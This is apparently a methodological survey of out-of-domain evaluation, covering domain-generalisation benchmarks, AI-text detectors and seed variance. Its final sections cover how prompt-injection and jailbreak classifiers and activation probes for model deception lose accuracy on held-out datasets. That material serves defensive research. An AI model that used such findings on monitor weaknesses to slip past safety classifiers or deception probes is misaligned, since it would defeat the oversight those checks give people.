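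- Training-domain validation: hold back a fifth of the reviews from each domain, pool them, and choose the setting with the highest accuracy on the pool.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation: for each setting, train on two kinds of review and test on the third, rotate until every kind has been the test, and average the three accuracies. Choose the setting with the highest average and retrain on all the reviews.
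- Test-domain validation, or oracle selection: choose the setting with the highest accuracy on a held-back share of the tweets.

Training-domain validation assumes that whatever works best on reviews will work best on tweets. Leave-one-domain-out validation assumes that moving from reviews to tweets resembles moving from one kind of review to another. It also takes three extra training runs per setting here, each leaving out one of the three training domains. Oracle selection needs no assumptions about the target because it uses target labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed only one evaluation on the target per setting and didn't use the results to decide when to stop training, but they still don't consider oracle selection a valid benchmark.

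These are some of the average accuracies from the original nine-algorithm study. MMD and DANN, like CORAL, are designed to make the features of different domains similar.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |

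Scores within a column differ little between methods. Apparent progress arises from comparing different methods across columns. The lowest oracle score of any rival, DANN's 68.2%, is higher than the 67.0% of plain training with training-domain validation. Tuning any of the eight rivals on the target and the baseline on the source would therefore produce an apparent lead of 1.2 to 2.4 points.

The effect is far larger on Colored MNIST, a set of artificially coloured digits in which the link between image and label changes from domain to domain. With oracle selection, IRM gets 70.2% and plain training 58.5%. With training-domain validation, they get 51.8% and 52.0%. The 20 candidates included good versions of IRM, but finding them required target labels. Researchers therefore need to disclose tuning on the target, because a reader who doesn't know which selection rule they used can't tell whether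 IRM solves this problem or does nothing for it.

Colored MNIST also accounts for about four-fifths of plain training's drop from 67.0% to 63.8% between the first two columns, so the averages alone are weak evidence that leave-one-domain-out is a worse rule for ordinary data.

Trying more settings also raises a method's best score by chance. If a researcher tries equally good settings whose test scores differ only by chance and reports the best score, it is expected to exceed the average by 1.2 standard deviations for 5 tries, 1.9 for 20 and 2.7 for 200. With a standard deviation of one point, a method with 200 tries would score about 1.6 points higher on average than an equally good one with 5. Giving every method the same number of tries removes this advantage, and choosing settings on validation data instead of test data removes most of the inflation in each method's score.

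Even with these precautions, the rankings of the competing methods changed between studies. MMD had the highest average under two of the three rules in the original study. In the expanded study, it ranked second to last under one of those rules and tied for last under the other, mainly because its accuracy on the DomainNet dataset fell from about 39% to 23%, with a standard error of more than nine points.

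### Five robustness methods on BOSS

Text has its own list of methods that are meant to improve robustness. Yuan and colleagues tested five of them on BOSS against plain fine-tuning, and again the baseline was hard to beat. EDA adds copies of the training texts with small random edits. FreeLB adds small worst-case disturbances to the word vectors during training. Focal loss gives more weight to examples that the model finds hard, while label smoothing discourages it from becoming completely confident. The ensemble method combines models to reduce reliance on shortcuts. Averaging each method's accuracy over the three outside test sets for each task gives:

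| Method | Sentiment | Toxicity | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 57.5 | 63.4 | 45.5 |
| EDA | 56.7 | 63.4 | 42.4 |
| FreeLB | 57.5 | 64.6 | 46.9 |
| Focal loss | 57.7 | 62.6 | 46.4 |
| Label smoothing | 56.6 | 62.8 | 46.2 |
| Ensemble | 53.4 | 57.8 | 23.6 |

FreeLB did best, but its gains come from a few datasets. On toxicity, it gained 6 points on AdvCivil and lost 1 or 2 points on each of the other two datasets. AdvCivil is adversarial, which favors a method that trains on worst-case disturbances. Across all five BOSS tasks, FreeLB beat plain fine-tuning on 9 of the 15 out-of-domain datasets, but a method with no real advantage would do at least that well about 30% of the time.

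Some of the table's numbers look wrong. EDA's toxicity scores match those of plain fine-tuning to two decimal places on all four datasets, and the ensemble scores 17.79% on two different inference sets. These are more likely copying errors than coincidences. Yuan and colleagues also write that they used T5-base, but the baseline's sentiment scores are identical to those they report elsewhere for T5-large. "T5-base" is probably a mistake in the text. If the methods did run on a smaller model than the baseline, the comparison would be unfair to them.

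A later paper, *SAFT* (2024), does report consistent gains over plain fine-tuning on BOSS. Its method updates only a small, adjustable share of the model's parameters. The main results give the "best OOD performance", and an appendix compares different shares. If the share was chosen because it scored highest on the out-of-domain datasets, this is oracle selection, and plain fine-tuning had no such setting to choose.

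### Which baseline a new detector should beat

Unequal comparisons are likely in research on detecting AI-written text, because researchers often publish a new benchmark and a new detector together. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that several of these papers compared a detector trained on the benchmark's own data with one that wasn't, which OpenAI had released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2's output. Shen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned an ordinary RoBERTa on each benchmark's training set.

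The MIRAGE benchmark shows that comparing methods under the same conditions makes a difference. Its training set has only 500 pairs of human and machine texts, and its own detector is called DetectAnyLLM.

| Detector | Trained on the 500 pairs? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2019 detector (RoBERTa-base) | No | 0.510 |
| DetectAnyLLM | Yes | 0.934 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa-base | Yes | 0.934 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large | Yes | 0.963 |

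DetectAnyLLM seems to improve performance from random guessing to excellent when compared with the 2019 detector, but by this metric it has no advantage over the same kind of network trained on the same data.

Longformer, which can read 4,096 tokens at once, had been the strongest detector on MAGE, a collection of text from ten domains and 27 language models. The original MAGE paper credited the long window. But the window explains little of Longformer's performance, because a RoBERTa-large that reads only the first 512 tokens did about as well. RoBERTa-large had a balanced accuracy of 89.2% on familiar data, compared with 90.5% for Longformer. The figures were 76.0% and 75.8% on four new datasets, and 68.6% and 66.9% after another model had paraphrased the texts.

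### FAID and access to the target

The benchmark FAID asks for one of three labels: human, machine, or written by both together. Its training texts are student theses and paper abstracts. In one of the prompts printed in *FAID* (2025), the model has to write a plausible abstract from nothing but a title. The unseen domain is essays from IELTS, an English test. Shen and colleagues compared their RoBERTa-base with FAID's own detector and an older one:

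| Detector | In-domain | Unseen domain | Unseen language models | Both unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-DetectAIve | 94.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| FAID's detector | 95.6 | 62.8 | 93.3 | 66.6 |
| RoBERTa | 93.7 | 72.7 | 92.7 | 67.7 |
| RoBERTa, tuned on target data | – | 91.5 | – | 88.2 |

FAID's detector beats RoBERTa by about 2 points in-domain but trails it by 10 on essays. On text from unseen language models, its lead is less than one point. RoBERTa's accuracy there varied by 1.5 points between runs, so this lead is too small to show which detector is better.

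The last row shows the same RoBERTa after extra training on the labelled validation texts released with each unseen test set. The rise from 72.7% to 91.5% measures the value of target labels, and it is nearly twice the difference between the two detectors. This suggests that the detectors without target data struggled because they hadn't learned what distinguishes the classes in essays, not because essays are especially hard to classify.

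Comparing RoBERTa's 91.5% with FAID's 62.8% would be misleading if only RoBERTa had seen essays. Shen and colleagues regard their extra training as the fair counterpart of FAID's technique, which looks up similar texts in a database. But storing texts for lookup is quite different from retraining a model on them, so the safest comparison of methods is still 72.7% to 62.8%.

Even in that comparison, Shen and colleagues copied the scores of FAID's detector from the paper that introduced it instead of running it again, and they tested RoBERTa on only the English part of the benchmark. Unless the copied scores are also for English alone, the two detectors were tested on different data. A one-point lead such as 67.7% to 66.6% is therefore too small to trust, though a ten-point lead may well remain after a rerun.

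### Detectors moved from one benchmark to another

Shen and colleagues also trained a separate RoBERTa model on each of four benchmarks and tested each model on all four. The IntelLabs benchmark contains reviews of scientific papers. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the TPR at 1% FPR.

| Trained on | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 1.000 / 99.9% | 0.533 / 3.4% | 0.785 / 34.0% | 0.752 / 26.2% |
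| MAGE | 0.931 / 52.9% | 0.982 / 80.1% | 0.718 / 3.8% | 0.787 / 24.2% |
| FAID | 0.949 / 83.2% | 0.551 / 3.5% | 0.997 / 92.4% | 0.828 / 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 0.995 / 89.1% | 0.605 / 11.9% | 0.920 / 4.2% | 0.976 / 78.4% |

Detectors average an AUROC of 0.989 and a TPR of 88% in-domain, but only 0.780 and 31% across benchmarks. Testing every detector on every benchmark also makes it possible to rule out difficulty as the cause. On MAGE, the detector trained on that benchmark gets an AUROC of 0.982, while the three trained on other benchmarks rank texts little better than chance. Their target drops, meaning how far their AUROC falls below that of the MAGE-trained detector, are between 0.38 and 0.45.

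OpenAI's 2019 detector does better on MAGE (0.725) than any of the three, which may be because many of the language models in MAGE are old. Improvements in detectors since 2019 don't help much if the training data no longer includes the kind of text in the test set.

The rows don't show which benchmark is best to train on, because the detectors differ in size. Shen and colleagues matched each detector to the size of the benchmark's own, so they used RoBERTa-large for MAGE and MIRAGE and RoBERTa-base for the other two. The detector trained on MIRAGE had the best average AUROC on other benchmarks with only 1,000 training texts, but this may be due to its larger network.

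Network size complicates the results for pooled training data too. When Shen and colleagues trained on three benchmarks and tested on the fourth, RoBERTa-large averaged an AUROC of 0.826. It beat the best single-source detector on two targets and lost to it on the other two. Identifying the best single source for each target requires target labels, however, so the average single-source detector is a fairer comparison. The pooled RoBERTa-large beats that average on all four targets. But a pooled RoBERTa-base averages only 0.785, compared with 0.780 for the single-source detectors, half of which use RoBERTa-large. Most of the gain may therefore come from the larger network rather than from pooling.

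### A milder shift and a worse false positive rate

Moving between benchmarks changes the topics, the language models and how researchers collected the texts. To isolate the effect of the domain, Shen and colleagues kept the language models the same and tested on each of MAGE's ten domains in turn, after training on the other nine.

Mean AUROC was 0.934, but mean TPR at 1% FPR was only 58.8%, ranging from 27% on XSum news articles to 87% on posts from the debating forum Change My View. The detector trained on all ten domains had an AUROC of 0.982 and a TPR of 80.1%, so the drop was about 0.05 in AUROC and 21 percentage points in TPR. With 500 human texts per domain, 1% FPR allows five false alarms, so a few unusual texts can change a domain's TPR.

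A user without labelled human texts from the new domain can't set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate and has to rely on the detector's own probabilities. The detector gave 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts (60.4%) a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written.

Nearly all of the confident errors were human texts labeled as machine-written. The detector gave 99.4% of the 10,000 texts a probability of at least 0.95 or at most 0.05, and about 69% of those predictions were correct. That leaves roughly 3,100 confident errors, of which at most about a hundred were among the 5,000 machine texts. AUROC stayed high because most machine texts still scored above most human ones, even though both scored close to 1. The section on theory describes this kind of threshold failure.

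### Two repairs and how they were chosen

To reduce these errors, Shen and colleagues adapted a detector to each new domain with ten labelled human texts and ten labelled machine texts. Mean TPR rose from 58.8% to 62.5%. Combining the adapted and original detectors raised it to 69.0%, with gains on nine of the ten domains.

Both methods used 20 labelled target texts and the original detector used none, so these numbers belong in separate columns. A fairer test would also fine-tune the original detector in the ordinary way on the same 20 texts. To combine the two detectors, Shen and colleagues tried nine fixed mixtures and several formulas that depend on a detector's confidence, and they report the best. The fixed mixtures in their appendix reach no more than 63.6%. The best formula leads by over five points, but this lead is in doubt because they appear to have chosen the formula on the same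 held-out domains they used to score it.

The results on HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers that none of the detectors had trained on, offer some independent support. The same formula raised mean TPR there from 89.6% to 92.1%, a smaller gain from a higher starting point. Adaptation alone lowered it to 86.0%.

### Linguistic features and a reversal that depends on the metric

A simpler detector might transfer better if it relies on properties common to all machine text. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, using a linear classifier on 284 features, such as vocabulary richness and part-of-speech frequencies. They restricted MAGE to texts in which a model continues a human opening, added text from newer language models, and retrained Longformer on the same data. The outside test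 used four new datasets with text from GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol.

| Detector | In-domain macro-F1 | In-domain AUROC | Outside macro-F1 | Outside AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 0.907 | 0.985 | 0.703 | 0.892 |
| Linguistic features | 0.832 | 0.969 | 0.811 | 0.883 |

Outside the training domains, the linguistic classifier overtakes Longformer on macro-F1, but Longformer keeps a slight lead on AUROC. The linguistic classifier's advantage therefore comes from its default threshold, which still works on the new data, rather than from ranking texts better. This helps someone with no labelled target texts, though Longformer might match its macro-F1 with a better threshold.

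El Attar and colleagues also tested two linguistic classifiers on each of MAGE's ten domains, one trained on that domain and one trained on the other nine. Mean macro-F1 was 0.903 for the first and 0.800 for the second, a target drop of 10 points even though the second had nine domains to learn from. The drop was 23 points for short stories from ROCStories, but for scientific writing the classifier trained on the other domains scored slightly higher.

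El Attar and colleagues' experiments with fewer features show that in-domain selection can pick a model that does worse on outside data. Removing ten of the eleven feature groups lowered in-domain macro-F1 from 83.2% to 78.0%, so a researcher with only in-domain validation data would keep all 284 features. On the outside datasets, however, a classifier using only the three measures of vocabulary richness scored 89.4%, while the full set scored 81.1%. The researchers present this as an analysis of the features. Anyone who reported 89.4% as a detector's cross-domain score would have to add that the features were chosen using the outside test results.

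The linguistic classifier's out-of-domain AUROC of 0.883 can't be compared directly with the 0.969 that Shen and colleagues report for RoBERTa-large on the same four datasets, because they used different training data and tested only on GPT-4 text. Longformer, which appears in both papers, has an AUROC of 0.940 in one and 0.892 in the other. A method's score can thus change by almost 5 points between two versions of the same benchmark, which is more than half of RoBERTa-large's apparent lead over the linguistic classifier.

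### The same recipe run 100 times

Even with identical data, settings and metrics, two training runs give different classifiers, because training involves random choices determined by a number called the seed. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, varying only the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

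On held-out MNLI examples, all 100 classifiers scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to reveal whether classifiers rely on shortcuts. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor", but a classifier will predict that it does if it has learned that a sentence implies any other made of the same words. On pairs like this, where the words overlap but the first sentence doesn't imply the second, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. On the subset of these pairs that only swap subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

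If those scores followed a bell curve, two runs of the same recipe would differ by about 14 points on average. A researcher with one run of an old method and one of a new method could easily publish such a difference as an improvement. But the scores may not follow a bell curve. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the 100 classifiers fall into two groups, one that uses sentence structure and one that mostly matches words. That work also found that training had led the groups to separate regions of possible solutions. An average over both groups may not describe either one, so publishing every run's score is worthwhile.

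The HANS result is an extreme case, because it comes from pairs where a common shortcut fails. Scores varied much less on the HANS pairs where the shortcuts give the right answer, and all 100 classifiers scored at least 93% on them. Variation on ordinary out-of-domain data seems to fall in between. In the FAID experiments, RoBERTa's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points in-domain, 0.8 on the unseen domain and 1.5 on unseen language models. Each figure comes from only three runs, but they suggest that the spread between runs in-domain is a poor guide to the spread elsewhere.

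Choosing the best run by its validation score may not help either. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset. For BERT-base, the top 15% of runs on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the paper estimates that only 0.21 would remain with an unlimited supply of test examples. Most of the runs that scored well had been lucky with the particular examples. For BERT-large, the standard deviation was 2.24 points, of which an estimated 2.08 would remain, so its runs did differ in quality.

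### How many seeds and domains a gain needs

Let s be the standard deviation between runs and d the true gain of one method over another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about 16 · (s/d)² runs. The spreads above give these numbers, with a minimum of two:

| Test | s, in points | To detect 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
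| RoBERTa on FAID's unseen domain | 0.8 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| RoBERTa on FAID's unseen language models | 1.5 | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| BERT-large on MRPC | 2.24 | 81 | 21 | 4 |
| BERT on HANS word-overlap pairs | 12 | 2,304 | 576 | 93 |

The formula is too lenient when it gives fewer than about five runs, because so few runs don't give a reliable estimate of the spread. A sensible plan is to start with five runs per method, estimate s on the out-of-domain data, and then calculate how many more runs the claimed gain requires. Three runs, a common choice, are enough only when the gain is large and scores on the test set vary little between runs.

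Extra runs can't support a claim about new domains in general, because that claim depends on how much the gain varies from one domain to the next. If s is now the standard deviation of the gain across domains, the number of domains needed is about 8 · (s/d)².

For example, across the ten MAGE domains, Shen and colleagues' combined detector gained 10.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 8.5. Six domains would be enough to detect a gain of that size, and with ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 16 points. Adaptation alone gained 3.7 points with a standard deviation of 10.5, and its interval runs from −4 to 11. Confirming a gain this small and variable would take more than 60 domains. These estimates are somewhat optimistic because the ten detectors share most of their training data and Shen and colleagues used a single seed for these experiments. The interval for the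 combined detector also doesn't account for how they chose its formula.

Few text benchmarks have close to 60 domains. BOSS has three out-of-domain test sets per task, and FreeLB's average gain of 1.2 points on toxicity has a 95% interval of about 10 points either way. Researchers can still support a claim about those particular datasets with enough runs. They need a much larger gain or many more domains to show that a method helps on unseen domains in general.

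## Holding out whole datasets when testing malicious-prompt classifiers

Malicious-prompt detection is one of the few text tasks with more than a handful of public datasets. A malicious-prompt classifier screens a language model's input for requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, and prompt injections. Jailbreaks try to bypass the model's safety rules, and prompt injections hide instructions in an email or web page that the model processes.

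Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 public datasets into a collection of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The main classifier is a linear probe, in this case a logistic regression on activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads a prompt. Fomin took 4,096 activations per prompt from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, at the end of the user's message.

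### Why a random split gives away the label

Many of these datasets contain only one class. AdvBench contains harmful requests, and Enron contains ordinary office emails. If a researcher pools the two and tests on a random fifth of the prompts, every test prompt comes from a source the classifier has already seen. A classifier that can tell an email from a one-line request then gets all of them right without learning what makes a prompt harmful. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), which trained a classifier to separate AdvBench requests from everyday instructions in the Alpaca dataset, acknowledges this problem. Because class and dataset coincide, its classifier may be using source, topic or phrasing.

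Pooling more datasets doesn't fix this. Fomin had 17 datasets after merging a small one into a similar one, and six of them are entirely malicious and five entirely benign. Based on Fomin's published counts, a classifier that could only recognise which dataset each prompt came from would be right about 90% of the time if it gave every prompt the more common label in its dataset. If it instead scored each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in its dataset, its AUROC would be 0.97. Results on a random split therefore do little to distinguish a classifier that detects attacks from one that recognises datasets.

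Classifiers that take the text itself as input have the same problem. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100% accuracy on a random split, in which 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. When three attack types were left out of training, accuracy was 75.5%.

### Leave-one-dataset-out, step by step

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) treats each dataset as a domain, much as DomainBed did with groups of images:

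1. Collect K datasets with the same two labels.
2. Remove one dataset, Dᵢ, completely.
3. Train a classifier on the other K − 1 datasets, and choose its settings there too.
4. Score it on Dᵢ.
5. Put Dᵢ back, remove the next dataset, and continue until each has been the test set once.

In symbols, the score for dataset i is

LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and M is a metric such as accuracy.

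Fomin compares these scores with scores from five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Both procedures test on every prompt, and they differ mainly in whether the training data includes other prompts from the same dataset as the test prompt. The gap between the two scores is therefore a kind of target drop.

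Step 3 is easy to violate. For the language models other than Llama, Fomin chose the layer to read by its average accuracy on the held-out datasets. This is a mild form of oracle selection, and it probably makes the published gaps slightly too small.

### The size of the gap

| Language model | AUROC, cross-validated | AUROC, datasets held out | Published gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
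| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two scores for Qwen-3.5-2B actually differ by 16.9 points.) A fall from 0.996 to 0.912 means the share of malicious-benign pairs ranked in the wrong order rises from 0.4% to 8.8%, a 22-fold increase.

Six of the datasets come with an official test split, which lets Fomin compare accuracy dataset by dataset. All the figures are for Llama-3.1-8B:

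| Dataset | Class | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Mixed | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | Malicious | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | Mixed | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| Enron | Benign | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Mixed | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | Mixed | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

The first accuracy column uses the official test splits and the second uses the prompts in the benchmark, so for Mosscap the comparison is between 27,728 prompts and 10,114 others. If the official split is easier, the gap will look too large. Scoring both classifiers on the official split would have avoided this. The Deepset split has only 116 prompts, which gives a standard error of almost 4 points, so its gap of 2.5 could be noise. The gaps of 16 points or more are much too large to be sampling noise.

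### Accuracy on a dataset with one class

On a dataset that is entirely malicious, accuracy equals recall, and a classifier that flags everything gets 100%. On an entirely benign dataset, accuracy equals specificity, or one minus the false positive rate. In the Enron row above, the false positive rate on office emails therefore rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

A high score on one of these datasets should be read alongside the score on a similar dataset from the other class. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated the procedure with 29 datasets. Its linear classifier caught all the attacks in InjecAgent, which come in the output of software tools, but it also flagged 93% of the prompts in xLAM and 99.6% of those in APIGen-MT, two datasets of harmless tool use. Each number comes from a separately trained classifier, because the dataset being tested was left out of training. Still,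 100% recall on attacks that involve tools is much less impressive if harmless tool use is flagged too.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) report the opposite failure in *False Sense of Security*. They trained each classifier on one benign and one malicious dataset, and accuracy on held-out prompts from the same pair was at least 98%. Accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on unseen benign datasets and by 56 to 99 points on unseen malicious ones. One classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B got 94.2% on the benign dataset Dolly and 7.5% on the malicious dataset HarmBench. Its balanced accuracy was 51%, about chance, because it labelled nearly all the prompts in both as benign. Without an AUROC, we can't tell whether a lower threshold would have helped.

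David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, compute AUROC for single-class datasets by ranking each held-out dataset's malicious prompts against a shared pool of benign prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.98 over nine datasets. TPR at 1% FPR averaged only 31%, ranging from 5% on Mosscap to 78% on AdvBench. Adding a short instruction that asks the language model to classify the prompt raised mean AUROC by up to 4 points, but they don't claim this closes the gap.

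### Pooled scores and per-dataset scores

*Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) calls a score across many datasets "micro" if it pools all the prompts before computing the metric and "macro" if it averages the datasets' separate scores. This macro average weights each dataset equally, whereas macro-F1 weights each class equally. The micro score estimates performance on traffic with the same mix of sources as the pooled prompts, while the macro average describes performance on a typical dataset.

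Pooling all prompts rather than comparing results on each dataset can change which method looks better. Fomin also trained a classifier on the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of them active at once. Each feature is meant to stand for one recognisable concept. Over all held-out prompts, this classifier got 74.5% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for the one trained on raw activations, but it scored higher on nine of the 17 datasets. BIPIA, the largest dataset with 15,000 prompts, accounts for about 5 points of the 7-point gap in overall accuracy.

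Pooling causes a further problem for AUROC, because a different classifier scores each held-out dataset. David and colleagues compared five designs that read activations from one position in the prompt or combine activations from many positions. The AUROC columns cover the seven datasets that have both classes, and accuracy covers all 29.

| Design | Pooled AUROC | Mean AUROC per dataset | Accuracy |
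|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one position | 0.796 | 0.814 | 77.5% |
| Linear, average of last 16 positions | 0.845 | 0.863 | 80.0% |
| Small neural network | 0.747 | 0.844 | 79.8% |
| Attention | 0.810 | 0.918 | 81.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.839 | 0.879 | 82.1% |

A different model does best in each column. Pooling alone lowers the small neural network's result by 10 points. It ranks prompts fairly well within each dataset, but a score of 0.3 from one of its classifiers may correspond to 0.8 from another.

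Fomin's 0.912 is also a pooled AUROC, so some of the gap between it and 0.996 may come from differences in the classifiers' score scales. Cross-validation has little of this problem because its five classifiers train on almost the same mix of data. The scales seem to shift in Fomin's experiments, where the best threshold for a held-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Comparisons of methods should therefore include the score for every dataset, with AUROC wherever both classes are present.

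### Variation between datasets and between random folds

Cross-validation also gives a false impression of precision. In *Latent Undertow*, the linear classifier's cross-validated AUROC was 0.998, with a standard deviation of 0.0001 between the five random folds. Between held-out datasets, the standard deviation of AUROC was 0.164, over a thousand times as large. For the other four designs it ranged from 0.057 to 0.131. (The paper contrasts the spread between folds with a spread of 0.25 to 0.30 between datasets, but the second figure is for accuracy.)

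Random folds contain the same mix of sources, so they differ only by chance, and with about 34,000 test prompts in each, they differ very little. Held-out datasets differ in format, topic and type of attack. Only the spread in scores across held-out datasets helps predict the score on a new dataset, and even that is a poor predictor. With seven datasets, a 95% interval for the linear classifier's mean AUROC runs from about 0.66 to 0.97.

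A classifier's score on a held-out dataset also depends on which datasets remain in training. Fomin tested linear classifiers on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and David and colleagues did the same, at the same position in the prompt. Accuracy was lower with the larger collection of datasets than with the smaller one, falling from 98.0% to 60.9% on the benign dataset OpenOrca and from 63.1% to 40.4% on BIPIA. The two papers trained their classifiers somewhat differently, so the extra datasets may not fully explain the drops. The score also depends on the language model. The classifier that detected 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks with Llama's activations detected none with those of Qwen-3.5-2B.

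### Do dataset shortcuts cause the gap?

These drops may occur because the classifiers learn to recognise datasets. To check this, Fomin first trained a separate classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using SAE features and 89.1% using raw activations. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time, and always naming the largest would be right about 14% of the time. The information needed for a shortcut is therefore easily available, but this doesn't show that the malicious-prompt classifier uses it.

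Fomin then looked for individual features whose importance depends on a single dataset. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j in a classifier trained on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is absent. The feature's retention is the lowest ratio over all the datasets:

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

A feature has a retention of 0.03 if its weight is 2.0 in the full classifier and falls to 0.06 when one particular dataset is removed, even if it stays at 1.8 or above when most of the others are removed individually. A negative retention means that the weight changed sign. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights are shortcuts for Llama and 22 of 50 for Gemma. Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts barely separate malicious from benign prompts overall. The other six do separate them, so comparing how often they fire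 in each class would not identify them as shortcuts.

Moving the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the share of shortcuts from 14% to 56%. A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. If only one dataset contains attacks hidden in tool output, a feature that correctly detects them will lose its weight when that dataset is removed. When two features carry much the same information, weight can shift from one to the other for no important reason. The measure can also miss a shortcut that several datasets share, because removing any one of them leaves the others in place.

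Removing the 14 features from Llama's classifier barely changed its mean AUROC on the held-out mixed datasets, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. If these features had caused the gap, removing them should have raised the score. Fomin suggests that other features compensate, which is plausible because the SAE supplies 131,072 features. The gap may also have other causes, such as types of attack that appear in only one dataset or different ideas of what counts as malicious, and Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause it.

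Fomin also tried a broader intervention, removing from the raw activations the 16 directions that best identify the dataset. This lowered the overall held-out score by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The score on LLMail, a set of email attacks, rose by 21 points, while the score on InjecAgent fell by 34. The directions that identify the dataset apparently also help to recognise attacks, so one can't simply delete them. Six other remedies, including reweighting the datasets and training the classifier to ignore their identity, changed the overall score by between −1.0 and +0.7 points.

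The average gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets with both classes, so single-class test sets don't fully explain it either. But the classifiers had also trained on single-class datasets, which may still have contributed to the gap.

Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence of superficial learning by changing the prompts instead of the classifier. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Classifiers that had recognised nearly all the originals still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions, so they had clearly learned something about how the malicious datasets phrase requests. However, each had trained on only two datasets, and a classifier trained on 17 might depend less on phrasing.

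### Classifiers that detect deception

Classifiers trained on a language model's activations to detect deception show a similar pattern. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) tested such classifiers on ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers. Classifiers trained on part of the dataset they were tested on had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A standard classifier, trained on simple facts stated under instructions to be honest or deceptive, averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. An AUROC of 0.374 is worse than chance and means that honest answers tend to get higher deception scores than deceptive ones.

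Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained classifiers on role-playing scenarios and tested them on three other datasets. AUROC was 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606, compared with 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 for classifiers trained on the target datasets, giving drops of 23, 8 and 26 points. They also found that a classifier fitted to the role-playing data could nearly match the target-trained ones if it used only 8 to 15 well-chosen directions in the activations. Choosing those directions required labels from the target datasets, so this is oracle selection, but it shows that the activations contain a signal that transfers and that ordinary training doesn't isolate it.

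Both experiments trained on one kind of data instead of pooling many datasets, so their drops aren't directly comparable with Fomin's. Some of the loss may also reflect real differences between kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues argue that concealing something and lying under pressure call for different detectors.

### How new is a held-out dataset?

Leaving out one dataset is a weak test if a similar one stays in training. Fomin tested this by holding out whole categories of datasets. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct requests for harmful content, and average accuracy on them fell from 71.1% when only one was held out to 44.6% when both were. Fomin also found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign, so some benign prompts in the held-out datasets had also appeared in training. For both reasons, the gap on a truly new kind of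 input could be larger than the published one.

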